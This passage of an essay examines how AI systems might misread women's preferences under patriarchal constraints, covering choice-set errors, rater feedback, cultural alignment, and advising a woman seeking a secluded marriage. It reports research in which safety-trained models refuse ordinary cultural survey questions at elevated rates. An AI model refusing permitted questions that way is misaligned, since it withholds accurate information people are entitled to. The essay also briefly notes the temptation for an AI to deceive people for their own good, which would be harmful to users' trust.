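Suppose the AI assumes that Zainab could have had freedom with security.

- Under hypothesis A, she would choose seclusion with a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88.
- Under hypothesis B, the probability is e² / (e² + e³), or 0.27.
- The probability of hypothesis A rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

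Now suppose the AI knows that her only alternative was freedom without security.

- Under hypothesis A, she would choose seclusion with a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1), or 0.95.
- Under hypothesis B, the probability is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88.
- The probability of hypothesis A rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.88), or about 52%.

With those options, Zainab would probably have chosen the secure home whether she liked seclusion or not, so her choice is very weak evidence that she likes it.

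More data of the same kind would strengthen the mistake. If the AI saw Zainab make the same choice five times and assumed each time that she could have had freedom with security, it would be more than 99% sure of hypothesis A. With the correct option set, it would be about 60% sure. Assuming that she chooses more carefully wouldn't help either. With a rationality parameter of 2, a single choice would raise the probability of hypothesis A to 89% under the wrong option set and leave it at 50% under the right one.

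An AI can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Zainab has a good salary and could have kept her home without living in seclusion. Her choice is then evidence that she really does value seclusion. An AI that assumes she was trapped will miss that evidence and leave its probability that she values seclusion at 52% when it should have raised it to 77%.

### The robot and the peanuts

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, introduced the idea that a system might be wrong about the options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one she notices, so she could not have chosen another. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

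Freedman and colleagues distinguish five classes of the error. To classify a case, they look for the best option among all those the person had or the robot thinks she had. In the classes whose names begin with A, she could have chosen that option, while in those that begin with B, the robot wrongly thinks she could have.

The researchers tested the classes with simulated robots on four small grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route available to her, and the robot inferred from it how much lava and delay mattered to her. They then measured "regret", which is how much worse the robot did with the wrong list of possible routes than with the right one. For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2.

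| Class | Could the person have chosen the best option? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some she lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | 0.00 |
| B2 | No | Adds some she lacked | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

Class B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long route with as much lava as possible.

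Such severe errors were rare. The median regret was zero in every class. A few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, account for much of the high mean in class B3. The researchers generated most of the lists at random, so the results show how bad the error can be but not how often a system would make it with real people.

If hypothesis B is true, Zainab's case belongs to class B3. (The class letters are unrelated to the hypothesis letters.) The AI's list includes the best option for her, freedom with security, though she could not have it, and omits freedom without security, which she could have had. Her choice is the worse of the two options on the list, so the AI's belief moves away from the truth. If hypothesis A is true, the case belongs to class A3. She chose the best option, and the wrong list only makes the AI more confident of something that happens to be correct.

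Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large option set, which makes class B3 less likely. If we add freedom without security to the AI's list for Zainab, the list contains all three options and her case moves to class B2, but the probability of hypothesis A falls only from just under 77% to just over 76%. The change is small because Zainab would be unlikely to choose the new option under either hypothesis, and the option that misleads the AI, freedom with security, is still on the list.

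The longer list does help the Zainab who has a salary. If the AI had wrongly assumed that she was trapped, adding freedom with security to the list would raise its estimate from 52% to 76%, almost where it should be. But it would then reach the same conclusion about both women, though only one had a real alternative to seclusion. A longer list therefore protects women with convictions from an AI that assumes they had no choice, but disadvantages women who had none. Freedman and colleagues' other suggestion, that the robot check its list with the person, would be more useful here.

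### Working out the options as well

An AI that doesn't know Zainab's options could try to infer them too. Suppose it starts out thinking that her alternative was equally likely to be freedom with security or freedom without it. After seeing her choice, it would give hypothesis A a probability of 61%. It would also give a probability of 61% to her not having had the option of freedom with security, because her choice is easier to explain if she had no good alternative.

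*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) uses this approach for robots that have to work with a partner whose abilities they don't know. The robot scores each hypothesis about the partner's abilities by how well it predicts both what the partner does and how a second agent responds to the partner. An AI might likewise learn about Zainab's options from the people around her. If her in-laws stopped speaking to a cousin who took a job, Zainab would probably lose their support too if she took one.

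Economists face the same problem when they study choices without seeing which options people had. This is harder when people's options depend on their values. For example, parents who would let a daughter work may also have raised her to want a job. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows that in such cases choices give only upper and lower bounds on how common each preference is.

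The bounds on how many women prefer freedom can be wide. Suppose that 60 of 100 women can choose between freedom and seclusion, and 30 of those 60 choose freedom. The other 40 have no choice. If their preferences are like those of the 60, about 50 of the 100 women prefer freedom. But if we know nothing about the 40, the number could be anywhere from 30 to 70.

A strict norm also makes choices harder to interpret because everyone behaves alike. Ribeiro (2026), in *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, studies groups whose members face a constraint that the researcher only partly knows. The members' preferences are easier to recover when their choices vary. The Gallup poll on veiling fits this pattern, since a woman's veil was informative only in countries where many women went without one.

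Outside changes in people's options, like the export booms in Shofia's study, can help here too. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (2022), Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini studied dialysis clinics, which are less likely to admit new patients when unusually busy. A patient who travels to a distant clinic when the nearer one is busy may have been unable to get into the nearer one. They show that they need two separate sources of outside variation to tell patients' preferences from clinics' refusals, and researchers who study seclusion would probably struggle to find even one.

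Jacquet and Montpetit (2026), in *Veiling and the Economic Integration of Muslim Women in France*, found that veiled Muslim women were 21.6 percentage points less likely than other Muslim women to be working, looking for work or studying. French civil servants are barred from wearing the veil at work, some private firms also forbid it, and experiments with job applications have found discrimination against veiled applicants. When Jacquet and Montpetit modelled the choices to veil and to work, poorer job prospects explained the gap better than religious objections to working did. An AI that assumed both groups had the same job prospects might instead infer that veiled women prefer to stay at home.

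In the same study, Jacquet and Montpetit found that personal faith explained more than twice as much of the variation in veiling as a woman's religious surroundings did. So an AI could reasonably treat a French woman's veil as some evidence of conviction, but it should be much slower to treat her unemployment as a preference. These conclusions depend on their choice of model, since their data come from a survey and not an experiment.

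Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that economists can work out how price changes affect people's welfare without knowing which products each person considered. They need to know how choices respond to prices and incomes, and the products that people consider must stay the same. The method is useful for evaluating a hotel tax but less useful for finding out whether Zainab likes seclusion, because it can measure welfare correctly without identifying people's preferences. A reform that led women to consider lives they had never thought of would also break the condition that the options considered stay the same.

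### Ratings and survey answers

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to train a language model on the choices of raters who pick the better of two answers. It gives each answer a score and assumes that a rater picks the first with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of the first − score of the second)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and a rationality parameter of 1. The developer knows exactly which options the rater chose between, because they are the two answers on the screen. The data don't include the options she has in her own life, though those options may be why she thinks one answer is better advice.

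Suppose one answer advises a wife to defer to her husband and the other advises her to insist on her own view. Suppose also that 80% of raters who depend on their husbands pick the deferential answer, as do 20% of raters with their own income. If three quarters of the raters are dependent, 65% of all raters pick it. The system will give the deferential answer a score about 0.62 higher, and a model trained on these scores will tend to recommend deference even to women with their own income, most of whom would reject that advice.

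The score depends on both the question and the answer, so a system could learn to score answers differently when the question mentions that the wife has a salary. But people often leave such facts out, and raters then have to imagine the wife's circumstances, perhaps by thinking of their own.

Zeng and colleagues also discuss learning from demonstrations, in which a system infers values from what an expert did. They note that the model behind this method assumes complete information about the available choices.

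Ratings can also mislead when raters are inattentive or answer by default. In Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), how strongly a rater leans towards an answer depends on the rater's attention multiplied by the difference in value between the answers, plus a default tendency. If the attention is 0.2 and the difference in value is 3, the rater picks the better answer 65% of the time. A rater with an attention of 1 would do the same if the difference were only 0.6. Xing proves that comparisons alone generally cannot separate values, attention and defaults. A rater who habitually approves of whatever sounds respectable may therefore look like one who has thought about wifely obedience and believes in it.

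Survey answers are even harder to interpret. When a woman agrees that a wife should always obey her husband, the data do not record what she might have risked by disagreeing, or what she could live on without a husband. Cultural alignment, which adjusts an AI's answers to match the values that people in a society report, can lead to the same misreading if it relies on such answers.

Collecting more records of a woman's choices will not necessarily help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for an AI that has to decide what a person would want from records of her past. Suppose two women would leave exactly the same records, but only one of them values seclusion. If an AI seeing those records guesses 70% of the time that the woman values seclusion, it will be right 70% of the time about the woman who does and only 30% of the time about the other.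 No method can be right more than half the time about both women from the records alone, however long they are. This limit no longer applies if the AI can ask each woman directly and get a reliable answer, or see what she does when her situation changes.

### What to ask besides the preference

An AI could ask Zainab to choose between options she does not have. Suppose it knows her real alternative and gives hypothesis A a 52% probability. It asks whether she would choose seclusion or freedom if her home were equally secure either way. If she chooses freedom, the probability falls to about 15%, and if she chooses seclusion, it rises to about 78%. Her answer would be much more informative than the choice she actually made.

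For *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education*, Andrew and Adams (2025) interviewed about 4,500 women caring for adolescent girls in Rajasthan, India. Most of the women had never been to school. In some questions, they compared two complete outcomes for an imaginary daughter, including her age at marriage, her education and her husband's characteristics, and chose the better one. In others, they decided whether to accept a single marriage offer without knowing what offers might follow. The first set of answers showed what parents wanted, and comparing it with the second let the researchers estimate what parents believed about future offers.

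On average, parents disliked college for a girl if it made no difference to whom she married, but they believed it greatly improved her chances of a good husband. An AI that saw only their decisions might conclude that they valued college for its own sake. An earlier version of the study, Adams-Prassl and Andrew's *Preferences and Beliefs in the Marriage Market for Young Brides*, found that parents strongly preferred to delay a daughter's marriage until she was eighteen. But they also believed that a girl's marriage prospects worsened with age once she had left school, so a parent who accepted an early offer might have preferred to wait.

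The method predicted that 23% of the girls would still be in school at eighteen, and five years later the actual figure was 25%. However, it estimates a group's average preferences, not a particular mother's. The researchers asked parents about imaginary daughters because marriage before eighteen is illegal in India, and parents might have given respectable answers about their own.

People can also be wrong about what they would do. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints*, asked women in West Bengal whether they would accept certain jobs, then offered jobs to some of them. Of the 1,250 women in the group chosen for offers, 42% had said yes but did not start work. In a later round, women chose between a job offer and a pressure cooker worth about 8% of their household's monthly income. A quarter of those with no earlier offer chose the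 job but did not start it.

Ho and colleagues suggest that many of the women learned of their relatives' objections only when they had a real offer to discuss, although the evidence for this is weak. If they are right, the women may have accurately reported what they wanted and misjudged only what their families would allow. An AI that learned from their answers could understand their values fairly well and still be wrong about what they would do.

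Having a real option may also change what someone wants. *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2026) found that both women and men in Bangladesh preferred husbands to work rather than wives. The researchers then gave a six-week job to either the husband or the wife, chosen at random. When they offered the households work again a year later, both spouses were more likely to want the wife to take it if she had had the first job. A hypothetical question before the first job would have missed this change. How an AI asks can also matter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

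Asking what would happen if Zainab refused helps an AI work out which options she had. If she would lose her home for going out alone, her alternative was freedom without security. If her family would only complain for a week, she could probably have had both.

As with Najima, interpreting her choice depends on the harm she expected, even if she was mistaken. She may also be afraid to answer honestly if her husband can read her messages.

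An AI must also avoid treating every bad consequence of refusing to obey as outside pressure. Maryam would feel guilty if she refused, but that guilt would come from her own religious beliefs. An AI that treated it like losing a home would conclude that she was trapped, when she was acting on a conviction.

An AI could also ask what Zainab wants for other women, much as a researcher might ask Salma about her daughter. But the answer may depend on who the other woman is. Blaydes and Gengler (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force*, found that Qataris had stronger reservations about women's work when asked to consider their own female relatives working alongside men. Focus groups suggested that worries within the family mattered more than other people's opinions. Someone who is happy for a stranger to work in a mixed office might therefore object to her own daughter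 doing so.

The stricter answer about a relative could be the more honest one, since it concerns someone the speaker cares about. But she may also be thinking of the risks her daughter would face, or of what the family would lose if something went wrong. As in Salma's case, it helps to specify in the question that the girl could support herself.

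## What an AI should do with such preferences

Suppose an AI has worked out that Zainab dislikes seclusion and accepts it for the sake of a secure home. Its developers still have to decide which values it should express by default when people in her country ask how wives ought to behave. They also have to decide how it should help Zainab when she asks for advice on keeping the peace with her in-laws.

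A model could help Farida make a good impression on a suitor's parents without telling her, or anyone else, that wives should obey. Similarly, a lawyer may get a client the best possible terms under an inheritance law and still think the law unjust.

### Default values for a society

In the simplest form of cultural alignment, if 70% of people in a country agree with a statement, the model's answers agree with it about 70% of the time. The best argument for this is that survey answers at least come from people who will live with the model's advice. A model built without the surveys still favors some views over others, because of its training data and the developer's decisions, and people in Egypt or Indonesia had no say in those.

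*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several things an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her interests, and moral values. One of Gabriel's objections to following revealed preferences is that they are adaptive. Citing Sen, he argues that people who have had few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. An AI that responds to their preferences could then act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

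That describes Jayamma as Nussbaum sees her, but not Farida, who knows what she wants and that she cannot get it. Farida's answers are still a poor guide to what she wants. Imagine a town of 100 women, 70 like Farida and 30 like Maryam, and suppose they tell pollsters what they tell their neighbours. While the wage is 40, all 100 say that wives should obey. After the factory raises it to 60, only the 30 like Maryam still say so. A model that matched the earlier survey would go on endorsing obedience in every conversation, even though 70 of the women stopped endorsing it when the wage rose.

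The model could also help sustain the norm. Suppose young men and their parents ask it what to expect of a wife, and its answers make them stricter, so that Farida's chance of a secure marriage without obedience falls from 20% to 5%. At the factory's wage, refusing is now worth 60 + 5 = 65 to her and professing obedience is worth 70, so she goes back to professing it, and the next survey seems to confirm that the model was right.

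Developers might instead ask what women would want if they had better options. Gabriel considers a related idea, that an AI should do what a person would want if she were rational and informed. That would not be enough here, since Farida is already both but lacks a better wage. If we imagine both women with better options, Farida drops the norm and Maryam keeps it. These answers are sensible, and they do not depend on how desperate either woman is today.

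This method requires deciding which better options to imagine, which is difficult. Farida changes her answer at any wage above 50, and Maryam only above 120, so the result depends largely on the wage chosen. Farida's answer also depends on whether the other women in town have better options too. The method works less well for a woman who has stopped wanting what she could not have. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, when preferences change in response to an oppressive setting, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old ones. In that case an AI cannot simply follow the better-informed set, and someone has to judge which preferences deserve more weight.

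Refusing at a wage of 40 leaves Farida 10 worse off, so it would be bad advice to tell her to act on what she would want at a wage of 60, even if we know what that is. Knowing what women would want in a fairer town helps decide what a model should say about the norm, but is much less useful for advising a woman who has to live in the town as it is.

### Agreed standards and fixed limits

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer standards that the people affected negotiate for each kind of AI system. Self-driving cars, for example, should follow the rules of the road no matter where their passengers want to go. Husbands, wives and mothers-in-law may never agree about obedience, but they might agree that an AI adviser should keep each person's questions private. This approach is attractive because people can agree on how a system should behave without first agreeing on how everyone should live.

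People come to a negotiation with the bargaining power they already have. A wife who could barely live on her own may accept a standard that wives should defer, for the same reason she defers at home. She may well express that acceptance in front of her husband.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this kind of problem and discuss conditions that would make an agreement fair. Everyone might have to gain relative to a fair starting position, or the standard might need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. A bride could reasonably reject a rule whose only justification is that she has nowhere else to go. This seems right, but much of what the negotiation was supposed to settle now depends on what counts as reasonable, and Maryam and a secular feminist may disagree about that.

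The researchers also mention giving more say to the people a harm affects most or, where people disagree sharply, putting all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. The second rule could backfire badly. In the earlier example of a reform that freed brides, the mother-in-law lost far more than the bride gained, so her objection would decide the outcome. A better procedure might be to consult young wives, divorced women and women with their own income separately and in private.

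Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that negotiation is safe, because people who hold bad values may write them into the agreement. They want a fixed minimum standard for every AI system instead. Under this standard, the system must aim to solve the user's actual problem, which they call competence, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt to local conventions and to the many value trade-offs on which reasonable people differ.

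Kazeev and Phan's best example is close to a patriarchal bargain. In Lebanon, 54% of people have used personal connections, known as *wasta*, to get public services. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions, not defects of character. They conclude that an AI that encoded these preferences would make the institutions harder to change. When everyone gets permits through relatives, each person has good reason to do the same, but an AI that helped people use those connections faster would not make the permit system fairer.

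The floor does not cover wifely obedience. An AI can refuse to help with bribery because bribery breaks the law, but Kazeev and Phan say that gender roles, unlike facts and laws, have no external benchmark, and that developers can only aggregate people's views about them. They want the floor to stop an AI from endorsing domestic violence, and it probably can, since beatings injure people and are often illegal. Deferring to a husband about where to live breaks no law and requires no lie. Competence may even be a reason to help with it, because they define success by the user's goal, and Farida's goal is a secure marriage.

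The Ipsos survey suggests that some people overestimate how many of their compatriots think wives should obey. By reporting the figures accurately, an AI could relieve some women of the need to profess a norm that neither they nor their neighbours believe in. It would also have to be accurate where most people do think wives should obey.

For restrictive gender norms, the most defensible default seems to be for a model to report accurately what people in a country say, including how men's and women's views differ, without adopting the majority's view as its own advice. When someone asks whether wives should obey their husbands, it can explain the main positions and the reasons people give for them. Negotiated standards can settle matters such as privacy. Violence and child marriage call for firm limits regardless of survey results, and developers should defend those limits openly as moral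 commitments, because they don't follow from accuracy or honesty.

### How models behave now

Current models do not follow any of these proposals consistently. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models choose when a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. Their test, PACT, has about 319,000 cases built from descriptions of customs around the world. In one, an American woman visiting a home in Afghanistan is about to go out with the family, and the model must choose whether she covers her hair with a hijab or only wears a loose scarf around her neck. The researchers varied the countries, ages and genders of the two people in each case, and which of them preferred to follow the custom.

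One study tested five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini. Meta's Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference most often. Mistral nearly always chose the norm, even when both people in the story would rather have ignored it. Instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, pushed Llama towards preferences and Mistral towards norms. So a woman who asks two models the same question may get opposite advice because of how two companies chose to train them.

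Country affected the models' choices more than any other personal attribute, shifting them by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models favored personal preferences more in Western and Latin American settings, and the norm more in the Middle East, North Africa and much of Asia. Llama sided with the norm most often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Models also gave people the least leeway when they were in their own country, and gave visitors more. On this pattern, a Pakistani woman in Pakistan would get less support for departing from a custom than a tourist would, even though she has to live with the custom for much longer.

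The models allowed women's preferences slightly more often than men's. But Borah and colleagues warn that a small difference in such choices does not rule out bias in models' explanations.

To compare models with people, the researchers asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do themselves and what others would consider appropriate. People disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, where they presumably know that the rules are negotiable. Models were poor at identifying which scenarios people disagreed about. Even for the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation between the variation in its answers and the variation in people's was only 0.24. Such a model may present a norm to a woman as settled when people around her disagree about it.

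PACT is less informative about bargains because Borah and colleagues left out every case where both people favour the norm, reasoning that there is no conflict to resolve. Farida's conversation with a suitor's mother would be left out, since both say that wives should obey. Yet there is a conflict between what Farida says and what she would say if she had a better wage.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models with the full training refused to answer 23.9% of the 29 questions on subjects that safety training often covers, such as gender equality, domestic violence and homosexuality, against 12.4% of harmless questions. Even when a model refuses, it computes probabilities for the possible answers. On the sensitive questions, these hidden probabilities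 were closer to the survey averages than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers call this an "alignment veto" because training seems to block accurate answers without erasing what the model has learned.

Most of the questions that models answered readily but inaccurately were about gender equality, so the problem there was mostly a wrong picture of what people say rather than a block that could be removed. Asking in the local language did not help. In Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, up from 46.5% in English, although opinion differs among those countries.

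Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether a model should express the values found in surveys, but they object that developers are now deciding this without asking the people concerned. Matching the surveys more closely would also have a drawback for women, because the researchers measured accuracy against national averages that combine both sexes. In the survey of Muslim Facebook users, men were much more willing than women to accept a husband's authority. A model that matched the average perfectly would therefore give a woman an answer that came largely from men.

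A model may also change its opinions when a user mentions where she lives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models under different instructions. When they told GPT-5.4 only that the user came from a certain country, its answers moved by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1 but came only 0.007 closer to what people there had said. When they asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, its answers came 0.073 closer. Results varied among the other models, but prediction worked best for three of the four.

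This supports separating prediction from advice. If a woman in Jordan asks what Jordanians think, the model should predict their views and say that it is predicting. If she asks whether to marry, her nationality is a reason for the model to look up the relevant law and customs, but hardly a reason to change its view of what wives owe their husbands.

### A request for a secluded marriage

Samira is 24 and lives with her brother's family. She asks an AI to help her write a letter persuading them to arrange her marriage into a household that keeps strict seclusion, but she does not say why she wants this.

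The letter could read much the same in three different situations. She might have become devout in a family that is not, like some of the women Mahmood met in Cairo. A supervisor might be harassing her at work while her brother takes her wages, and a strict household would support her without sending her out to work. Or she may have a particular man in mind, whose mother will accept only a secluded bride.

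The AI could simply write the letter. Samira is an adult, the marriage is hers, and she knows her family far better than any AI does. If the AI questioned her motives but would help someone else plan a beach wedding without question, she could fairly complain that it was treating her as a dupe. But if she is trying to get away from the supervisor, she might be giving up her freedom to solve a problem that a different job would solve, and she would not learn that from the letter.

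Or the AI could argue with her. A friend might well point out that in seclusion she would lose an income and much of her contact with other people, and would find it hard to leave if the marriage went badly. But urging her to defy her family would be dangerous, because she would bear all the consequences if the AI were wrong about her alternatives.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostel for working women in the next town has a bed for Samira and can help her find a job. On an invented scale, she values the hostel at 70 and the secluded marriage at 50. If she walked out and the hostel turned her away, she would have an angry family and no marriage, an outcome she values at 10.

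| What the AI does | If there is a bed | If there is no bed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter and says nothing else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuades her to leave home at once | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Offers to write the letter and tells her about the hostel, so that she can ask first | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Urging her to leave is better than writing the letter only if the chance of a hostel bed is above two thirds, and an AI will rarely know that it is. Telling her about the hostel is better than either because she can find out whether it has a bed before she commits. But if her brother reads her messages, and the risk that he finds out she asked leaves her worse off by more than 10 on average, just writing the letter is better.

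If Samira wants seclusion out of conviction, she might value the marriage at 90. The hostel would then make no difference to her decision, and she would have lost only the few seconds it took to read about it. The AI therefore has good reason to mention alternatives even when it cannot tell whether she is bargaining, provided it mentions them only once.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that does not assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. They leave open how much an assistant should volunteer. An assistant should probably tell Samira more than she asked for, because her request concerns most of the rest of her life.

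### What a helpful reply would contain

The AI could agree to help, and ask what she hopes the marriage will give her and what would happen if her family said no. Before it names a hostel, it should also ask whether anyone else can see her messages. Two or three questions are enough, since a woman who needed courage to ask for a letter may not come back if the AI asks too many.

Her answer should change what the AI does next.

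- If she says that God asks this of her and she has thought about it for years, the AI can help her to explain that to her family. It need not bring up the hostel again.
- If she says that she cannot stand another year at the factory, it can mention other jobs, the hostel or a less strict household, and write the letter if she still wants it.
- If she says that her brother will stop paying for their mother's medicine unless she marries, the letter is no longer the main problem. She may need help with the medicine, or advice from a local women's organisation, before she decides anything.
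- If she would rather not explain, the AI can still write the letter and mention an alternative briefly.

The AI could also help Samira get better terms. As in Agarwal's account of bargaining, what she could live on without her husband will affect how he treats her, and that may be easier to improve before the wedding than after. She might ask for savings in her own name, regular visits to her mother, and the freedom to see a doctor without permission. Where the law allows conditions in a marriage contract, she could ask for these in writing. A devout woman and a woman who is bargaining could both want these things, so the AI can suggest them without knowing which she is.

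The AI must be honest whichever choice it favors. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system that aims at good outcomes will have a reason to deceive people for their own good. An AI that thinks Samira should choose the hostel must not tell her that a bed is certain when it isn't, or exaggerate how often secluded wives are unhappy. Kazeev and Phan would also let an AI write a persuasive pitch but not invent a testimonial for it, and the same rule applies to the letter. If Samira has said she would feel safer in a strict household, the AI can write that, but it should not make up an imam's approval or a cousin's happy marriage.

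### When help strengthens the norm

One letter will do little to strengthen seclusion as an institution, but the same model may write such letters for thousands of women. If it writes in every letter that decent women stay indoors, the families who receive them will have more reason to believe that everyone thinks so.

The AI can reduce this effect by sticking to Samira's own reasons. "I would be happier in a household like this" may persuade her brother just as well as "a good woman does not go out to work", and it does not condemn his other sister, who goes out to work. If Samira insists that she believes the general claim, the AI can present it as her belief.

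Writing the letter may also change Samira's own views. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after they have chosen it, especially when they were unsure to begin with. A woman who is half inclined towards seclusion could read ten fluent arguments for it, send them to her brother in her own name, and come to agree with them. An AI that gave her ten fluent arguments against seclusion could influence her in the same way. This is another reason to ask what she wants from the marriage before drafting anything.

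If the AI refused to help Samira, she would probably marry anyway, on worse terms. Some critics will say that negotiating good terms for secluded wives makes an unjust system more comfortable and so helps it last, and they may be right about the system. Savings or a phone of her own might keep a woman in a marriage she would otherwise have left, but they might also make it possible for her to leave. Reformers have better ways to change the norm, such as creating jobs that women can reach safely, and none of these requires the AI to refuse to help Samira.

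### Other people in the house

Suppose Samira also asks the AI to recommend marrying her fifteen-year-old sister to the groom's younger brother. The AI should refuse that part. Samira's reasons for choosing seclusion may justify helping her choose it for herself, but they give her no authority over her sister's schooling or marriage. If she is worried about leaving the girl alone in their brother's house, the AI can help her find an aunt or a school that would take the girl in.

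Gabriel also objects to following preferences because people have preferences about how others behave, and counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. He suggests that moral principles can combine a user's direction with fixed limits, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. That makes the sister's case easy. Harder cases will come later, when Samira is a mother-in-law and asks how to stop her son's wife from going out alone. The AI could help her talk about what worries her or what she is afraid of losing, but it should not help her frighten or monitor the younger woman.

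The request could also come from Samira's brother, using her phone and her name, and an AI cannot easily check. If the AI writes the letter only from reasons the user supplies, and says plainly that Samira is free to change her mind, the letter will be less useful to a brother who wants to pressure her.

Developers can test whether a model handles such requests well by sending it Samira's message repeatedly, changing one detail each time. Its help should change if she has savings, a friend with a spare room or a brother who reads her phone, because these affect what she can safely do. It should change much less if she lives in Canada instead of Pakistan, with the same money and relatives and similar laws. If the model mentions the hostel to her in Canada but offers only a letter in Pakistan, it is inferring what she wants from where she lives. Borah and colleagues' results suggest this could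 happen, but their study varied country, age and gender, not class or income, so it doesn't show how much a model would adjust its advice to what a woman could live on.
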